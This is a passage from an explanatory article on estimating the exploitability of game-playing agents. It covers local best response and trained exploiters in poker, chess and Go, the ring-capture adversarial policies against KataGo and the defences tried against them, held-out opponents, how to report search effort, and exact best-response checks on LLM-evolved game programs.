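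The researchers scored all three methods by the equilibrium mixtures of their populations, so the comparison followed their rule about using the same solver. Even so, the combined game made high regrets look low and changed the order of the methods. Fictitious play had the highest regret in the full game but the lowest in the combined game.

The order could change only because the shortfall differed between methods. Wang, Ma and Wellman suggest that fictitious play's strategies were harder for the other methods' strategies to exploit because fictitious play trains against an even mixture of all the strategies it has found so far.

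How the pool was built may also have contributed. Nash response trains against its own equilibrium mixtures, so for almost every mixture used to score Nash response, the pool contains an opponent trained to exploit it. The pool has no such opponents for fictitious play's equilibrium mixtures, because fictitious play never trains against them. If this is the reason, more runs of the same three methods wouldn't help much, but training one new exploiter against each mixture would.

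### How local best response works

Instead of pooling existing strategies, one can design an exploiter. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, did this for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Their method, local best response (LBR), needs no training, but it must be able to ask the program under test how likely it would be to take each action with any hand. It plays as follows:

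1. At the start, it lists the 1,326 possible two-card hands, removes any that contain its own cards, and treats the rest as equally likely for the opponent.
2. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would take that action with it. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.
3. On its own turn, it calculates its chance of winning against these hands by dealing out every possible set of remaining public cards.
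4. It estimates the value of calling and of each bet size. It assumes that the opponent either folds immediately or that both players check and call until the end.
5. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is above zero.

Let P be the pot, c the amount needed to call, and a the size of the bet on top of that. If the opponent folds with probability f, and LBR beats the hands that don't fold with probability w, then:

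value of betting = f × P + (1 − f) × [ w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a) ]

Suppose all the public cards have been dealt, the pot is 6 big blinds, and LBR can check. The program is equally likely to have a strong, medium or weak hand, and LBR beats only the weak one. Checking wins the pot a third of the time, so it is worth 2 big blinds on average. If the program would fold its medium and weak hands to a bet of 3, betting wins 6 two-thirds of the time and loses 3 otherwise, so it is worth 4 − 1 = 3 and LBR bluffs.

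LBR plays legal poker and uses only information that a best response could also use, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from luck in the cards.

### Poker programs that looked almost equal

The leading programs of the time solved a smaller version of the game and applied the solution to the real one. Card abstraction groups similar hands and treats them as identical. Betting abstraction allows only a few bet sizes, and the program treats any other bet as one of these.

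The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition beat each other by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With only those three in the reference population, none of them would have a restricted exploitability above 0.024 big blinds. Lisý and Bowling were able to test the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, but not the winner, Baby Tartanian8. They also tested two older competition programs, and one program that used no card abstraction and only two bet sizes. LBR won these amounts, in big blinds per hand:

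| Program | Fold or call only | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hyperborean 2013** | 1.05 | 0.62 | 5.06 |
| **Hyperborean 2014** | 0.72 | 0.57 | 4.68 |
| **Slumbot 2016** | 0.52 | 0.76 | 3.76 |
| **Act1 2016** | 0.41 | 2.43 | 3.30 |
| **No card abstraction** | −0.42 | 1.61 | 2.40 |

In the last column, all four programs with card abstraction lost more than 3 big blinds per hand, while folding every hand would have lost only 0.75. For Slumbot and Act1, the exploitability measured against the population of three leading programs would have been less than 1% of what LBR found. The tournament was also a poor guide to which of the two was more exploitable, since Slumbot had beaten Act1 but LBR won more from Slumbot.

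The results depended heavily on how the researchers restricted LBR. Against the 2013 program, LBR won 5.06 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, but 0.62 when it could bet in all four. LBR can do worse with more options because it doesn't account for information revealed later in the hand. A true best response could never do worse, because it could ignore the extra options.

For example, suppose each player starts with 200 big blinds and one is a program that always calls. The best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if it is more likely than not to be ahead. It bets in half of all hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, so it earns 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won only 34 when it could bet in every round, because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. It won 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds.

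### Training an exploiter

LBR's assumption that both players will check and call to the end makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues developed approximate best response, which replaces that assumption with learning so that the method could work in almost any two-player zero-sum game.

The agent under test stays fixed while the exploiter trains against it. Before each move, the exploiter guesses what the agent is holding, weighting each possibility by its correct probability given the agent's play so far. It then simulates many continuations, 800 per move in the card games. A neural network suggests which moves to explore and, when a simulation stops early, estimates how the game would end. Training teaches the network to predict the moves the search selects and the final results, which improves the next search.

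One of their targets was the weak Leduc poker agent mentioned earlier. Its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of an agent that plays at random. The trained exploiter won 4.46 from it over both seats, or 93% of what was available. The near-equilibrium opponent won 0.72 in each seat, or 1.44 over both, which is only 30% of what was available and shows that even a very strong player can be a poor exploiter.

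How well a near-equilibrium opponent exploits an agent depends on the game. In Liar's Dice, the near-equilibrium opponent won about 87% of what could be won from an agent trained in the same way. A population of near-equilibrium strategies could therefore reveal most of an agent's exploitability in one game and miss most of it in another.

Training also takes far more computation than a population test. In Leduc poker, training took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as calculating the best response exactly. For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialized processors for a day. They recommend the method only for games where exact calculation isn't feasible.

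### What each method missed

LBR and the trained exploiter are restricted too, the first by its one-step planning and the second by what it manages to learn. Timbers and colleagues compared them on three very simple strategies in a version of Texas hold'em, where they knew the exact answers. NashConv is in big blinds per game:

| Strategy under test | NashConv | Share found by LBR | Share found by the trained exploiter |
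|---|---|---|---|
| **Always folds** | 1.50 | 99.7% | 100% |
| **Always calls** | 2.33 | 99.1% | 69% |
| **Plays at random** | 8.80 | 64.6% | 98.9% |

LBR did well against the strategy that always calls because its assumption about the rest of the hand was correct. It did badly against random play, which takes several steps of planning to exploit fully. The trained exploiter had the opposite results. Both methods give lower bounds, so a researcher can run both and keep the higher figure, which in this test would have been at least 98.9% of the exploitability each time. Without the exact answers, though, a researcher could not have told from either figure that a third of the exploitability was missing.

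LBR can even lose to an exploitable program. Lisý and Bowling calculated that the program without card abstraction would lose 0.09 big blinds per hand to a best response limited to the program's own bet sizes. LBR lost 0.54 to it with those same sizes but won 2.40 when it could use others, because the program responded badly to bet sizes outside its own set. LBR still won 1.85 with only the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and an all-in bet. A reference population whose members all used the program's own bet sizes would never have made the bets that exposed this weakness.

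In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against several versions of an agent modelled on AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself. The exploiters beat an early version but not the later ones. The researchers think the exploiters never won a first game against the later versions, so they had no success to learn from. Those versions were still far from perfect, since the strongest could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above its level 5 setting. A population that included stronger settings of Stockfish might have tested them harder than the trained exploiters did.

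### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman program

Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that beat their Go agent by taking advantage of how computers score the game. It steered play towards a final position that counted as a win for the exploiter under computer rules, although human players would have removed the dead stones and given the agent the win. Later work found a weakness that doesn't depend on the scoring rules, which makes it harder to dismiss as a technicality.

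Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023; early version 2022). They trained an adversary by playing it against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

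Their first adversary also relied on scoring. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against this version and got a completely different adversary. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo often predicts a win with over 99% confidence until one move before the capture.

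Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations, and its strength depends on the number of search steps, called visits. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players, but at that setting it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

Yet the adversary doesn't play Go well. It loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against.

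Choosing a population by playing strength would therefore exclude the adversary, just as it would exclude antiflatbot from the rock-paper-scissors bots. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, KataGo's restricted exploitability is about 0.95 if the population includes the adversary. Without the adversary, it is zero or below if KataGo beats every other member.

The adversary beats KataGo while playing far below the level of top programs, so testing a top program only against strong opponents is not enough. There was some reason to expect otherwise, since Wang, Gleave and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. If this held without exception, only opponents near the top would matter.

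The adversary's poor results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also understate how vulnerable those programs are. A team member who is an expert Go player learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games and used it to beat Leela Zero with 100,000 visits. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo in the same way. A fixed exploiter trained against one agent may do poorly against another with the same weakness because it doesn't adapt.

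### Defences against the Go attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a new version with 32 visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the adversary further. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games against that version with 4,096 visits.

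Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two of their own. One was a nine-round contest in which they alternately trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary and trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the weakness. These were some of the adversaries' win rates:

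| Defence | An adversary from before the defence, or one used in it | An adversary trained against the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| **Ring positions in training** | 0% (32 visits) | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | Under 5% (256 visits) | 81% (512 visits) |
| **Vision transformer** | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

The figures in the first row come from the May 2023 and May 2024 versions of KataGo. In all three rows, the defence seemed to work against the older adversary, but the defended program lost most of its games to a newly trained one.

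Most of the new adversaries used another form of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues note that the differences between the rings barely matter to a human player, but learning about one ring didn't enable the programs to recognize another. One adversary used an unrelated trick. It led KataGo to give away two stones, then used the rule against repeating a position to block the recapture. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

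The defences made attacks harder. The adversary's win rate against the nine-round program fell from 81% with 512 visits to 4% with 4,096 visits. But another adversary still won 42% of games with 65,536 visits. As of these 2024 tests, no defence had withstood a newly trained adversary, although each protected well against adversaries it had already faced.

### Adding trained exploiters to the population

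One remedy is to train exploiters and add them to the population. AlphaStar's league did this for StarCraft. Besides its main agents, the league included agents trained only to beat the current main agents and others trained to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. Copies of these exploiters stayed in the league, so the main agents kept playing against them.

Both Go teams suggest that training with populations, as in PSRO, could make programs more robust than self-play does. Neither tested a full league in Go, but the nine-round contest resembles one on a small scale. Its programs usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, so the training prevented old weaknesses from returning. But all the adversaries used some version of the ring attack, which left the programs open to new versions.

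The main obstacle is the time it takes to find exploiters. In the nine-round contest, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for faster attack methods that produce more varied adversaries. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, though their experiments don't show how large it would have to be.

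Training an agent against an exploiter also makes that exploiter less useful for scoring the agent, because the agent's restricted exploitability falls even if other exploiters work as well as before. The original ring adversary became almost useless as a test of KataGo within about five months, although the underlying weakness remained.

### Held-out opponents

Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping some opponents out of training and using them only for the final test. Tseng and colleagues tested the nine-round program this way. They trained a separate adversary without access to the versions of KataGo from the earlier rounds, starting from an early checkpoint that did not yet use the ring attack. The adversary won 81% of its games, which gives the program a restricted exploitability of 0.62 when a win counts as 1 point and a loss as −1. That figure would have been negative with only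 the adversaries from the program's own training as opponents.

Even a fixed set of held-out opponents can lack strong exploiters. The ring adversary was a held-out opponent for the vision transformer, and it won only 2.5% of games. After further training against the transformer, it won 78%. A more demanding test would therefore also hold out the procedure for training adversaries, and run it against each new agent.

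Training new exploiters against every agent gives up much of the computation saved by using a population. A compromise is to test every agent against the population and train new exploiters only against the agents that do best. Agents that lose heavily to the population don't need the second test, because those losses already show a serious weakness.

Held-out opponents also become less useful as people learn about them. If developers can see which opponents beat their agent, they can train against those opponents before the next test. Developers without access to the opponents can still learn about them through repeated testing, but more slowly.

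### Reporting the effort

The result of a search for exploiters means little unless readers know how thorough the search was. In the Diplomacy tests, for example, using a stronger exploiter changed which method appeared most exploitable. Useful details include the amount of computation used, the exploiter's starting point, its access to the agent, and how much the agent could search before each move.

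In the Go studies, training the original ring adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of what KataGo's own training had taken, while the earlier passing trick took only 20. This roughly hundredfold difference suggests that blocking the passing trick made KataGo harder to exploit, but it doesn't directly measure how much harder, because the ring adversary also trained against versions of KataGo that searched ahead.

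The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program used less than 5% as much computation as that program's training. Most of its success came early. After 500 days of processing, it won more than 60% of games when the program used 256 visits. When the program used 4,096 visits, the adversary was still winning 4% of games after 1,401 days, and its progress had stalled. Reporting only the 81% or only the 4% would give very different impressions of the same defence.

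Effort figures are a limited measure of safety because they cover only attacks that somebody found, and a better method might find one with less effort. Copying an attack can take even less. The team's Go expert learned the strategy from game records, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server without computer help.

Reports of failed searches need the same details. If the chess exploiter never won a game during training, its result is little evidence of whether a better-designed search would succeed. Tseng and colleagues also suggest checking whether an agent makes game-losing mistakes that a human would avoid, a standard that doesn't depend on the amount of training. All three Go defences failed this test too.

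### Checking against exact best responses

In small games, researchers can avoid these difficulties by computing an exact best response. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, released in September 2026, computed exact best responses to programs that had developed entirely through matches against other programs. A language model repeatedly rewrote the programs' code. The process kept the versions that did best against the current opponent and did not directly reward low exploitability. When progress stalled, the best version became the new opponent.

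The researchers turned each program into an explicit strategy by running its search 20 times at every decision point and averaging its choices. They then calculated the best response in three small games. With 1,000 simulations per move, the exploitabilities, averaged over the two players, were:

| Program | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random play** | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
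| **Standard search** | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| **Evolved search** | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| **Evolved search with evolved estimates of good moves and positions** | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
| **The same, with evolved guesses about hidden cards or dice** | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| **Equilibrium-finding algorithm, 100 rounds** | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

The evolved search method was less exploitable than standard search in all three games, although the difference in Liar's Dice was small enough to be noise. Progress against a changing series of opponents can therefore also improve worst-case performance. But in Leduc poker, even the best evolved program was more than nine times as exploitable as the strategy from an ordinary equilibrium-finding algorithm.

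The guesses about hidden cards had helped against the opponents used during evolution. They rely on an opponent's moves revealing something about its hand, as ordinary players' moves often do. A best response can exploit this by bluffing. Averaged over all the settings tested, adding the guesses changed exploitability by −0.008 in Kuhn poker, +0.059 in Leduc poker and +0.021 in Liar's Dice. The paper treats this as a null result, showing no benefit in the worst case but not proving harm. The larger increase in the table for Leduc poker, from 0.907 to 1.207, varied widely between evolution runs.

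The exact test works only for games with up to about 100,000 decision points. Leduc poker has 936 and Liar's Dice has 24,576. The paper's main comparison covers more than 400 games and ranks the programs by their results in matches against 15 other search methods.
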